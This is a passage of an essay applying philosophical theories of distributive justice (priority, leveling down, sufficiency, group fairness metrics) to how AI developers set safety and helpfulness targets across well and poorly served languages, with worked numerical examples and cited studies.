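1. Raise one of the poor from 0 to 3 and lower each of the 400 rich by 1. By the new rule, this is an improvement.
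2. Repeat the step for each of the other 99 poor people. Every step is an improvement, and at the end the poor are at 3 and the rich at 100.
3. Now compare two small societies of five. In one, a single person is at 3 and four are at 100. In the other, the single person is at 0 and the four are at 200. Most people would accept that such large gains for four people outweigh a loss of 3 for one, so the second society is better.
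4. Make 100 copies of each society. If the second is better than the first, 100 copies of it should be better than 100 copies of the first. But those copies are exactly the starting point and the end point of the first two steps, so the end point is worse than the start, even though every step was an improvement.

The same thing could happen to a developer over many releases. Each release might clearly help one small language community and barely hurt users of the strong languages, but a hundred such releases could leave those users much worse off. A developer who adopts the rule should also track the total loss since a fixed starting date.

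Fleurbaey and colleagues describe several possible solutions but endorse none. One is to let priority for the worst-off grow with the size of the population, which means giving up the assumption about copies. Another is to deny that large gains to people who are already very well off can outweigh even a small loss to someone desperately poor. The second seems easier to defend for medical or crisis advice than for everyday convenience. But among people with similar lives, we would still have to decide how large a loss must be before it counts.

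### Does a group's score show how badly off its members are?

The calculations so far mostly treat a group's score as its members' well-being. Prioritarians care about how well people's lives go, and Parfit lists many ways of being worse off, including poverty, poor health, few opportunities and an early death. A low score in someone's own language is at most a small part of how badly off they are.

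The difference can change the decision even when the model's scores are identical. Suppose the rest of life is worth 400 units to everyone in group A. If it is also worth 400 to everyone in group B, as might be roughly true of Breton speakers in France, the square root makes a point for B count only about 1.03 times as much as a point for A. That is below the break-even weight of 1.125, so option 1 wins. If the rest of life is worth only 100 units to everyone in B, as it might be for many Igbo speakers, a point for B counts about 1.7 times as much, and option 2 wins.

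Averages for a whole language also leave out differences in income among its speakers. Group A may include many poor people, who lose two points under option 2 like everyone else in A. If one in five people in A were as badly off as those in B, the weight on B's gains would fall from 1.7 to about 1.5, which is still enough to favor option 2. In group B, the Igbo speakers who use an AI model are probably richer than those who don't, so national income figures would exaggerate how badly off B's users are.

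A low score is still relevant to a prioritarian, because people who cannot get reliable medical or legal information in their language may be worse off as a result, especially if they speak no other. A developer could check this by surveying users about what other help they have, and use the answers to set the weights.

Parfit distinguishes giving priority to people whose lives go worst as a whole from giving it to people who are worst off when they receive help, and allows that both may count. If the present moment counts, a rich English speaker who is thinking about suicide has a stronger claim to a safe answer than a poor Igbo speaker who wants a recipe. A developer can respond to present need more easily than to lifetime well-being, since a conversation is more likely to reveal a crisis than an income.

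## Is it ever right to make some users worse off for equality?

Of the four hypothetical versions of the model, only option 4 serves both groups equally well, with a score of 60 for each. Option 1 also scores 60 for group B, but it scores 95 for group A. Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, still have a reason to prefer option 4, and many philosophers take this as a sign that egalitarianism is mistaken. This objection doesn't apply to safety measures that leave English speakers worse off but help someone else, although it can seem to rule those out too.

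### The leveling-down objection

Parfit uses the name "telic egalitarians" for people who think inequality makes an outcome worse, whatever its effects. His objection to their view has four steps:

1. Suppose it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. Then the disappearance of inequality is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
3. Inequality disappears if the better-off suffer some misfortune that leaves them as badly off as everyone else.
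4. So that misfortune is in one way a change for the better, although it is worse for some people and better for nobody.

Many people find the last step absurd and therefore reject the first. In Parfit's starkest example, if inequality in natural endowments is bad, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for those who are already blind. Replacing option 1 with option 4 has the same structure, because in 1,000 exchanges it adds 315 failures in group A and prevents none in group B.

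Nearly all egalitarians would agree that a developer shouldn't release option 4, so the critic has to go further and claim that there is nothing good about the equal result. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that critics of software that forces equal results across groups make the same objection.

### Three kinds of loss

People can easily call any loss to the better-off "leveling down". Three changes from option 1 show why that is too broad.

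| Change from option 1 | Group A | Group B | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| To option 4 (60 and 60) | −35 | 0 | Nobody |
| To option 2 (93 and 76) | −2 | +16 | Group B |
| To a version that scores 55 for both | −40 | −5 | Nobody |

The objection applies fully to option 4 and to the version that scores 55, because both close the gap without helping anyone. It doesn't apply to option 2, where group A loses two points so that group B can gain sixteen. A developer can choose option 2 without valuing equality at all, for example because a point does more good in group B. Users in group A could still argue that they lose too much, but that is a dispute about how much weight group B should get.

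A trade between groups can still include some leveling down. Compared with option 2, option 3 lowers A's score by nine points and raises B's by two. Suppose the developer could also have built a version that scores 92 for A and 78 for B. That version would give B the same gain while taking only one point from A, so the other eight points A loses under option 3 would not help B. Before accepting a loss to one group, a developer should therefore check whether a smaller loss would help the other group as much.

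Whether a change makes users worse off also depends on what is measured. If a developer adds stricter filters against cyberattacks in every language, helpfulness scores may fall for both groups. But both groups may also suffer fewer attacks, which a helpfulness score doesn't measure, so the change could benefit everyone.

### Better in one way, worse overall

Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value, which Parfit calls the pluralist view. In his example, most pluralists would prefer an outcome with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150, because the gain is large and the inequality is tiny. But most would rank an outcome with half at 101 and half at 200 below everyone at 150, although its average is slightly higher.

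A developer could build this view into a target by subtracting a penalty for the gap between groups:

$$V = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

With the user-weighted average, option 2 ranks first when λ (lambda) is between about 0.01 and 0.72, option 3 ranks first between 0.72 and 3.9, and option 4 ranks first only above 3.9. At that point the developer would give up almost four points of average score to narrow the gap by one point. A pluralist can therefore care a good deal about equality without choosing option 4.

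A smaller λ can still rank option 4 above option 1, even if neither comes first. Each point that group A alone gains raises the average by 0.9 and the gap by 1, so if λ is above 0.9, A's gain counts as a change for the worse. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) calls people who accept this kind of result Strong Egalitarians. Moderates think that a gain that hurts nobody always makes the outcome better overall, despite the inequality it creates. But a Moderate who prefers half at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100 can still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the unequal outcome has an average of 135.

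With this formula, a Moderate must keep λ below the better-off group's share of users. If only 10% of users were in that group, λ would have to stay below 0.1, and the penalty could rarely change a decision. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that the objection similarly limits pluralists, who can give inequality only minimal weight under one way of measuring how bad it is.

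Pluralism explains why egalitarians don't have to release option 4. But pluralists still have to accept that A's 315 extra failures make the outcome better in some way, and pluralism doesn't explain how.

### Can a change be better if it is better for nobody?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that consequence. He thinks the objection gets most of its force from a premise he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He offers two counterexamples to it.

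In the first, which he adapts from Parfit, a generation can have children now and use up its resources, or save resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people, with better lives. If the parents have children now, those children have no complaint, since they would not otherwise have existed, and the parents are better off. Nobody is worse off, yet most people think the parents chose the worse policy.

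The other counterexample is an afterlife in which mass murderers fare better than saints. Making the murderers' lives even better harms no one, but many people would think it bad. The philosopher John Broome answers that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin then removes the saints, leaving only sinners who live far better than they deserve. If that is still unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome replies that justice concerns only how people fare relative to one another, so a world of happy sinners contains no injustice. But then a world where everyone has a wonderful life and one where everyone has a wretched life would be equally just, provided the decent stay proportionately ahead. Temkin thinks it is also unjust to punish people more than they deserve, whatever happens to others.

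The example of the sinners won't persuade someone who doesn't believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The example of the two generations is more convincing, but it depends on different people existing in each outcome, while options 1 and 4 affect the same users. Even if the Slogan is false, equality might have no value of its own. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* argues that we can keep many ideals that go beyond benefits to people and still reject egalitarianism.

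Temkin values equality because he thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off through no fault of their own. Speakers of group B's language did nothing to deserve a worse model, so the gap may well be unfair. It is much harder to believe that making the model worse for group A makes up for any of that unfairness. Lang asks in *Levelling down revisited* why only egalitarians should face the objection. Under any theory of who should get what, including one based on desert, a change that harms someone and benefits nobody may sometimes bring the distribution closer to the ideal.

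### Inequality as an injustice

Another way out is what Parfit calls the deontic view, which holds that inequality is unjust but not bad in itself. On many versions of this view, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but not to have the others brought down. The gap in option 1 would then be a reason to improve the model for group B, but not to make it worse for group A.

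On this view, how the gap arose can matter. Parfit imagines a gust of wind unequally scattering resources that people were about to share equally. Nobody has shown favoritism, so a duty only to avoid favoritism gives no reason to correct the result. A developer could likewise say that the shortage of training text in B's language is nobody's fault. That excuse is weaker if the developer chose to spend its data budget on languages that already had plenty of text.

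O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, quotes Scanlon's principle that an agent who owes the same benefit to every member of a group must give them all the same level of it, unless there is a special justification for doing otherwise. Customers who pay the same subscription in both languages could appeal to this principle. A real shortage of text might justify some difference between them, at least until the developer can collect more.

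O'Neill doubts that deontic egalitarians escape the objection. If justice includes a duty to promote equality, that duty can give people a reason to level down, which critics can also call absurd. A view that only levels up would avoid this, but he considers it egalitarian only in a weak sense. For a developer, it hardly matters whether the view counts as egalitarian, since the duty to raise group B is what could change a safety target.

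The deontic view has a drawback. Parfit describes a divided world whose two halves don't know of each other. Half the people could be at 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 145. Nobody produced the inequality, so a deontic egalitarian has no grounds for calling the unequal outcome worse. A prioritarian can call it worse, but only with a curve that favors the worse off slightly more than the square root does, because the square root puts the unequal outcome just ahead.

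The related competing claims view, developed by Fleurbaey, Otsuka and Voorhoeve, still compares people with one another, but only people with something at stake have a claim. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are than those with conflicting interests. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, defends a modified version and argues that it avoids the leveling-down objection. Nobody in group B gains or loses when option 4 replaces option 1, so nobody there has a claim to the change, while everyone in group A has a claim against it. Between options 1 and 2, each person in B has a stronger claim than each person in A, but A has nine times as many people, so the view still needs a rule for weighing the claims, such as limited aggregation.

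### Status, power and competition

O'Neill thinks equality matters because it affects how people relate to each other. Large inequalities can create humiliating differences in status, put some people in the power of others, and damage the self-respect of those at the bottom. He compares a class-divided society, where half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 150, with a classless one where everyone has 99. Everyone is worse off overall in the classless society, but nobody has to defer to a superior class. He thinks this makes it better in one respect, and perhaps on balance.

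In his view, nearly every real case of leveling down resembles this one, because somebody gains in status or self-respect. He accepts the objection only for an extreme case in which equality brings none of its usual benefits, because everyone falls to 75 and the two halves of society take turns oppressing each other.

Option 4 is closer to that extreme case than to the classless society. It contains no oppression, but making the model worse for group A would do little for the standing of people in group B, most of whom would never hear about it. O'Neill says inequality matters less between people who barely interact, so the argument is stronger when the two groups deal with each other regularly. For example, a gap between English and Igbo speakers would matter more among applicants to one Nigerian employer than between people on different continents.

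Those applicants may also be competing for a positional good, whose value to a person depends on how their share compares with other people's. If the model writes much better job applications in English, Igbo speakers may get fewer interviews. Making the English applications worse could then get Igbo speakers more interviews. *More on Positional Goods* (2004) summarizes an argument that leveling down of this kind can leave some people better off in absolute terms. If it does, the leveling-down objection no longer fully applies, because someone gains.

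*Priority and Position* argues that positional goods still give no robust reason to level down. Many goods are valuable both in themselves and relative to what others have, and a model that writes worse applications may also explain a tenancy agreement badly. The positional argument for leveling down is weakest for safety itself, since a correct warning about mixing two medicines is worth just as much to a patient whether or not other patients get one.

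### Does the objection also count against prioritarians?

Much of prioritarianism's appeal is that it avoids the leveling-down objection, but the philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that it faces the same problem. Because benefits to the better-off count for less on this view, removing them raises the average value of the benefits that remain. If the moral value of each score is its square root, option 1 has about 0.104 units of value per point and option 4 has 0.129, so leveling down is an improvement by that measure.

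Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, replies that prioritarians care about total moral value, which falls when the better-off lose something. In the same example, value per user drops from 9.55 to 7.75. He adds that leveling down might also raise people's average height, but this wouldn't count against a view that attaches no value to height. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that Persson's argument depends on assuming that anyone indifferent to the average value of benefits must also be indifferent to their overall value. That assumption seems wrong, since a shopkeeper can want higher total sales without caring about the average size of a sale. Persson defended his argument in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion* (2011), though he said he doesn't find the leveling-down objection serious.

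Temkin develops a more modest version of Persson's point. Suppose we could give the same benefit to a badly-off person or a well-off one. Prioritarians think helping the badly-off person would improve the world more, so they already believe that the value of an outcome depends on something besides how much people benefit. This makes it harder for them to dismiss egalitarians for believing the same. But prioritarians never have to call a change better when it helps nobody, so they can still answer the objection in a way that telic egalitarians can't.

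### Sharing a loss to get a fault fixed

Equality can also be a means of helping the worse-served group. If a fault affects only group B, 90% of a developer's customers never notice it, and the developer may leave it unfixed for years. If the developer restricts the model for everyone until it fixes the fault, its main customers will complain, which will give it a strong commercial reason to act. Group A's loss helps nobody at first, but it could lead to a lasting gain for group B.

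This pressure helps group B only if customers notice the loss and know its cause, and the developer can repair the fault. The developer must also respond by improving the model for B, when it could satisfy most customers just by lifting the restriction on A. And group A must not switch to another company's model, because that would remove the pressure.

Even then, the gain has to outweigh the loss. Suppose the restriction lowers group A's score by five points for six months, and repairing the fault would raise group B's by 16 points for two years. Weighted by each group's share of users, the loss is 0.9 × 5 × 6 = 27 point-months and the possible gain is 0.1 × 16 × 24 = 38.4. The restriction breaks even only if it raises the chance of a repair by about 70 percentage points, or about 12 if it lasts one month. Counting a point for B twice as much as a point for A would halve both of these thresholds.

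Advertising provides some indirect evidence. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the people who saw a housing ad more closely match, by gender and estimated race, the people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's new system. The system made the audiences more balanced but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They then tried splitting an advertiser's budget instead, which cost advertisers less than Meta's system and showed the ads to more people in every group.

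Advertisers are Meta's paying customers, so by the instrumental argument their higher costs should have pushed the company towards the better method. But Meta did not tell advertisers about the system's adjustments or the resulting costs, so they could hardly complain. Imana and colleagues also cite research in which fairness rules discouraged advertisers from taking part, which suggests that customers who do notice a loss may leave instead of complaining. Their study did not test whether visible costs would have led to a faster repair.

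A direct test would compare how quickly developers fix faults that affect only a weak language with how quickly they fix similar faults that affect everyone. The faults would have to be equally hard to fix, because engineers usually have more data and more native speakers to help them in English. A developer with several faults in weak languages could run a better test by choosing at random which restrictions to extend to all users, then recording how long each fix took, how much the weak language's score improved, and how many customers left.

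A developer may be able to create the same pressure to fix the fault without making the model worse for anyone, for example by tying managers' bonuses to group B's score. When safeguards against helping with weapons fail in a poorly served language, the main customers already share the danger, so the developer may only need to tell them about it.

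## Setting a minimum for every group

A developer can reject leveling down and still think that option 1, which scores 95 for group A and 60 for group B, treats group B badly. The objection is that 60 isn't good enough, and it would still apply if group A scored 60 too. Sufficientarians take a similar view of justice in general. They care most that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same amount. For a safety target, their view suggests raising every group to a minimum score and then maximizing the average.

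### Why having enough might come first

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, retell an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a leading sufficientarian. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. Equal shares of four units would save no one, while unequal shares could save eight. The example counts against equal shares, but it doesn't show that a minimum should take priority, since anyone who wants to save the most lives would also choose unequal shares.

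In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Roger Crisp (2003) makes a fuller case, starting from two problems for prioritarians. One is that tiny benefits to enough well-off people can outweigh a large benefit to a few badly-off people. With the weights in Crisp's example, giving 15,000 well-off people a very good chocolate each does more good than relieving the severe pain of ten others.

The other problem arises when we can give fine wine either to ten rich people at a welfare level of 80 or to 10,000 even richer people at 90. Crisp sees no reason to favor the ten merely because they are worse off, since everyone in the example has so much that priority no longer matters.

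Crisp concludes that priority for the worse off should stop at a threshold. An impartial, compassionate observer would care especially about people who are badly off, but wouldn't feel compassion for someone who already has enough. Nontrivial benefits to people below the threshold therefore take absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Below the threshold, a benefit counts for more when it is larger, reaches more people or goes to people who are worse off. Nobody above the threshold has priority, and Crisp considers maximizing total welfare one plausible rule for that group.

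### How much depends on where the line lies

The table applies the floor to the four versions of the model and then picks the highest user-weighted average among those that pass.

| Floor | Options that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or lower | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Option 1 |
| Above 60, up to 76 | 2 and 3 | Option 2 |
| Above 76, up to 78 | 3 | Option 3 |
| Above 78 | None | None |

A floor of 75 leads to option 2, and a floor of 77 leads to option 3, which is nine points worse for group A than option 2 and two points better for group B. Hardly anyone could explain why 77 is enough and 76 is not.

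Crisp accepts a similar result. With a threshold of 25, he would raise one person from 22 to 24 before raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Carl Knight objects that strict priority for the floor is excessive, partly because it ignores the size of the competing benefits and the number of people who would get them. He suggests balancing sufficiency against other aims. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits is a narrower way to avoid the result, if two fewer failures in 100 exchanges count as trivial.

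*Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a softer view that removes the jump by gradually shrinking the extra weight for the worse-off to nothing as they approach the threshold. Suppose a point for group B counts double at a score of 60. Whether the threshold is 75 or 77, the points between 60 and 76 then count on average about one and a half times as much as a point for group A, which is enough to make option 2 better than option 1. The next two points count almost the same as anyone else's, so option 3 falls well short under either threshold. But this view doesn't guarantee group B a minimum score, so small losses to enough people in group A can again outweigh a large gain in group B, a problem the strict threshold solved.

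Crisp sets the threshold at the level of welfare needed for a sufficiently good life, and suggests that eighty high-quality years would be enough, but a developer can't turn that into a test score. Like Parfit, though, Crisp allows that present suffering can justify giving someone priority. That is a reason to set a higher minimum for requests made in a crisis than for recipe requests, in every language.

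### Minimum rate constraints

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, propose floors as a replacement for the equality requirements common in fairness software, which they criticize for leveling down. Their "minimum rate constraint" takes some measure *M*, such as the share of cancers that a screening program detects, and requires every group *a* to reach a level *t*:

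$$M(a) \geq t \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Under an equality requirement, *M* would instead have to be the same for every group. A developer can achieve this by lowering the better-off group's rate, which never helps to meet a floor.

They demonstrate the difference on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to practice predicting who has a high income. Their program gives each person a positive or negative decision. They made many versions of it by moving the cutoff for a positive decision separately for each group, then discarded every version that another beat on both accuracy and fairness.

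The researchers first required equal rates of positive decisions. As they tightened the requirement, the better-off group's rate kept falling. At the extreme, the program made the same decision about everyone, which made the rates equal but the program useless. When they instead required a minimum rate for every group, the worse-off group's rate rose until it met the other group's, then both rose together. Accuracy dropped sharply as the minimum approached 100%, because more than three quarters of the people in the data are in the negative class.

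Their other example uses the true negative rate, the share of people in the negative class who get a negative decision. The pattern was the same, though noisier. Requiring equality tended to lower the better-off group's rate, while setting a minimum raised the worse-off group's rate until the gap almost closed.

In a final comparison, women got far fewer positive decisions than men when there was no constraint. Requiring equal rates raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A high minimum raised the women's rate to the men's original rate without changing the men's, but it lost more accuracy than requiring equal rates. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as the equality rule did, also without changing the men's, and lost less accuracy than that rule, but the women's rate stayed below the men's. Reaching the same degree of equality usually reduces accuracy more with a minimum than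 with an equality rule, because a minimum rules out making the better-off group worse off, which would lose less accuracy.

These results come from one dataset and were measured on the records used to build the program, not on new records, where the researchers expected noise to obscure the results. A more important limit for chatbots is that moving a cutoff only trades one kind of error for the other, so a developer could meet any minimum for refusing harmful requests in Igbo by blocking most harmless ones too. A second minimum for answering harmless requests would prevent this, but there may be no cutoff that satisfies both. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for decisions such as risky surgery, where both kinds of error do harm.

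### Losses above the floor

A floor gives the developer no reason to make group A worse off, but it doesn't prevent the developer from doing so. With a floor of 75, a version scoring 80 for A and 76 for B passes, as does option 2. Maximizing the average rules that version out in this example because most users are in group A.

A minimum would not protect a small group that the model serves well. Suppose the minimum is 75, and 10% of users score 95 while the other 90% score 80. A change that lowers the small group to 76 and raises the large one to 83 increases the average from 81.5 to 82.3 and keeps everyone above the minimum. But the small group loses 19 points so that the large group, which was already above the minimum, can gain three.

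Both *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggest giving each group its own baseline and rejecting any change that would take the group below it. If the baseline is the group's present score, only Pareto improvements are allowed, meaning changes that help at least one group and harm none. That would also block the move from option 1 to option 2. A baseline of 92 for group A would allow option 2 and still exclude option 3. The developer then has to defend two numbers, what group B needs and how much group A can fairly lose.

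### When the group passes and its members don't

Sufficientarians care whether people have enough, and a group's average may not show how many do, a problem Hertweck and colleagues describe in general terms. Suppose a score of 75 is enough for each user, and a group passes if its average is at least 75. If 95% of a group's users score 74 and 5% score 99, the average is 75.25 and the group passes, though almost nobody in it has enough. If 95% score 76 and 5% score 40, the average is 74.2 and the group fails, though nearly everyone in it has enough.

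Their alternative sets a minimum for the share of people in each group who have enough. If *U* is how well the model serves a person, *t* is enough and *m* is the required share, then

$$P(U \geq t \mid \text{group } a) \geq m \quad \text{for every group } a$$

With *t* at 75 and *m* at 90%, the two groups get the right verdicts. But the minimum would still not protect the 5% who score 40, and if they all spoke one dialect, the developer might never notice. Measuring *U* for individual users would also require many graded conversations with each one, so a developer would probably have to measure it for smaller groups instead, such as speakers of a particular dialect.

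### What the industry has agreed to

The Frontier Model Forum comes close to recommending floors in its brief on testing for weapons and cyber risks. It suggests three tiers of languages, because nobody can test all 7,000 or so in depth. Developers would test a model's full capability in the first tier and its basic capability in the second. They would choose the first-tier languages by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available data. The third tier, for languages in which models are weak, would combine "a minimum safety floor" with research funding.

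The Forum doesn't say what the floor should measure or how high it should be. The languages that depend most on the floor would also get the least testing, which makes it hard to know whether a model has reached it. The Forum is more specific about reporting. It warns against relying on a single aggregate score and wants results broken down by language, dialect or script, kind of harm, and method of attack, with a record of how often the graders disagreed. No one can check a floor for each language without figures like these.

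Companies made a broader promise at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI among those behind the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. One is about publishing data on how people use AI, and the other is about languages.

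Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes a promise that companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts", with "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. The promise covers only testing, so a company could keep it in full and still release a model after finding that it scores 40 in Igbo.

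In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) still call the commitment a massive step forward. To keep it from becoming a formality, they want testing by people independent of the companies, regular publication of detailed results, and reports to the communities on what has improved. These steps would let outsiders see which languages fall short, even without an agreed minimum.

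No company or regulator appears to have published a numerical safety minimum for each language. Meta came close with Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from 2024. NVIDIA's hosted copy of the model card refers to languages that "meet performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness", but that passage doesn't give figures for the thresholds.

### A floor that no model reaches

If the developer sets the floor at 79, none of the four options passes. Knight describes the standard sufficientarian aim as giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible. That aim would select option 3, where group B gets 78. A floor that no option meets therefore works like maximin, with the same large loss for group A, and a developer who sets an ambitious floor to be safe may adopt maximin without meaning to.

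Counting how many groups pass would avoid this problem but create a worse one. Suppose a model scores 74 in two languages and 40 in a third, and each language has the same number of speakers. The developer can raise the first two scores by one point each or the third by 25. With a floor of 75, counting would favor the first choice, because it brings two languages up to standard and the second brings none. But speakers of the third language need help most and would gain far more. Crisp's principle favors them because, below the threshold, it gives more weight to larger benefits and to people who are worse off.

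The developer could also withhold the model from everyone until it passes, using the shared loss to force an improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this to Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A ruling could settle that question but can't end a shortage of Igbo text, so an unreachable floor could keep a useful model from group A for years and do little for group B.

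### Groups too small to measure

Even a reachable floor is hard to check. If a model's true score in a language is 76 and the developer tests 300 requests, the measured score will reach the floor of 75 only about two times in three. The problem grows with the number of languages. A model with a true score of 80 in each of 30 languages would have roughly a one in three chance of measuring below the floor in at least one.

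The developer therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Showing with 95% confidence that a score of 76 is not actually below 75 takes about 5,000 requests, and few of the languages in which a model is weak have nearly that many. According to Bhatia and colleagues, many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark. For the most dangerous subjects, the Frontier Model Forum wants graders who are both native speakers and experts in the field, and few people are both.

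The opposite rule, which fails a language only on clear evidence that it is below the floor, rewards developers for testing less, because a language with fewer tests is more likely to pass. With 20 test requests, even a score of 60 could easily come from a model whose true score is 75. Pooling several small languages gives a larger sample, but a strong result in one can then hide a weak result in another.

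A reasonable compromise is to require a minimum number of tests as well as a minimum score for each language, and to report languages with too few tests as unknown. This makes neglect visible, but it also means more work for the developer in the languages where testing is hardest.

### Passing by withdrawing service

Suppose the developer of option 1 stops serving group B, which makes up a tenth of its users. The remaining users all score 95, so the model now passes a floor of 75 and its average rises from 91.5 to 95, even though group B can no longer use it.

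Meta's approach to Llama is a mild form of this. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* says that the company did not tune Llama 3.1 for safety beyond its eight supported languages, and leaves any further training for other languages to developers. Meta says Llama 4 supports 12. The model card strongly discourages developers from letting the model converse in unsupported languages without more work of their own. Declaring a language unsupported takes it out of the target but does not protect the people who speak it. The model may still answer in that language, and someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot built on it will probably never have read the model card.

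To close this loophole, a developer could keep counting users it has stopped serving and give them a score of zero. But zero is too low if the service was doing them more harm than good.

### When no service is better than unsafe service

Let *p* be the share of exchanges in which the model helps, *q* the share in which it gives an unsafe answer, and suppose refusals do neither good nor harm. If a helpful answer is worth *b*, an unsafe one does harm *h*, and the user would otherwise get help worth *a* elsewhere, the service is better than none when

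$$p\,b - q\,h > a$$

Suppose that in one language the model helps 60% of the time, gives unsafe answers 20% of the time and refuses the rest. For someone with no other source of help, *a* is zero, and the model is worth having as long as an unsafe answer does less than three times as much harm as a helpful answer does good. That is plausible for help with a job application but not for the dose of a child's medicine. If the user could instead call a clinic whose help is worth half as much as a helpful answer, an unsafe answer must do less than half as much harm as a helpful one does good, a test the model would fail for most medical questions.

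Withdrawing a chatbot from a language can also leave its users with something worse. Some will switch to another company's chatbot, and if it is less helpful and more dangerous, the withdrawal only harms them. Others will write in English they barely know. The harm from a bad answer also depends on whether users can recognize it. They have less warning of a wrong dose when the answer is fluent than when its grammar is broken.

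The Wikimedia movement faced a similar choice over its Greenlandic encyclopedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* quotes a member of the movement's Language Committee accepting a proposal to close it. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced "nonsense that could misrepresent the language". Readers lost little of value when it closed. Leaving it open could have done lasting damage, because AI models learn from text on the web, and false Greenlandic there can make the next model's Greenlandic worse.

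A chatbot that helps 60% of the time is a harder case, because withdrawing it takes away a lot of useful help. A developer would usually do better to withdraw single subjects than the whole language, since the balance of benefit and harm is so different for a job application than for a medicine. The model could give the number of a clinic whose staff speak the language instead of suggesting a dose. For requests that endanger everyone, blocking the subject in that language also removes a weak point that attackers could exploit.

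This only works if the model can identify which requests concern medicine, and it may be bad at that in a language it handles poorly. Translating each request into English before sorting it might help, at least for words that are translated correctly. Speakers of the language are best placed to judge whether the remaining service is worth having. A developer could show a sample of them real answers, good and bad, tell them how often each kind occurs, and ask which subjects they would rather the model not answer questions about.

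## What fairness metrics assume about justice

Computer scientists have turned some of these views about justice into formulas called group fairness metrics. They designed most of these metrics for programs that sort people, such as those that decide who gets a loan or a medical test. The best-known metrics measure only the difference between groups, so a program that serves everyone equally badly gets a perfect score. Some common measures of safety across languages have the same weakness.

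### Three ways to compare two groups

Let *D* be a program's decision, *Y* the truth about the case and *A* the group. For a model's refusals, *D* = 1 means that the model refuses a request, and *Y* = 1 means that the request is harmful. Three standard requirements for groups *a* and *b* are demographic parity,

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=b)$$

equal opportunity,

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

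and equalized odds,

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Demographic parity requires the model to refuse the same share of all requests in both languages. Equal opportunity requires this only for harmful requests, which makes unsafe response rates equal if every harmful request the model fails to refuse gets a harmful answer. Equalized odds also requires the model to refuse the same share of harmless requests in both languages.

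Real programs rarely meet these requirements exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) measure equal opportunity by the difference between the two rates, and equalized odds by the sum of both differences. They point out that a program gets a perfect score of zero if it decides at random or always makes the same decision. The table shows this for three invented models, with refusal rates in percent for languages A and B.

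| | Harmful requests refused (A, B) | Harmless requests refused (A, B) | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 98, 90 | 2, 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Refuses everything | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | **0** | **0** |
| Tosses a coin | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | **0** | **0** |

The metrics can also conflict. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which satisfies a requirement called predictive parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a later proof that when groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfectly accurate program can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds.

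The same conflict can arise with a safety filter. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in each of two languages, which satisfies equalized odds. If 10% of requests are harmful in the first language and 1% in the second, about two thirds of the blocked requests are harmful in the first but only 15% in the second. If the company suspended everyone whose request the filter blocked, most of the suspended users in the second language would be innocent.

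### Why the most accurate fair program levels down

Parity sets the difference between two groups' rates but not how high or low those rates are. Developers usually determine that by choosing the most accurate program that meets the parity requirement. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why this tends to make the better-off group worse off.
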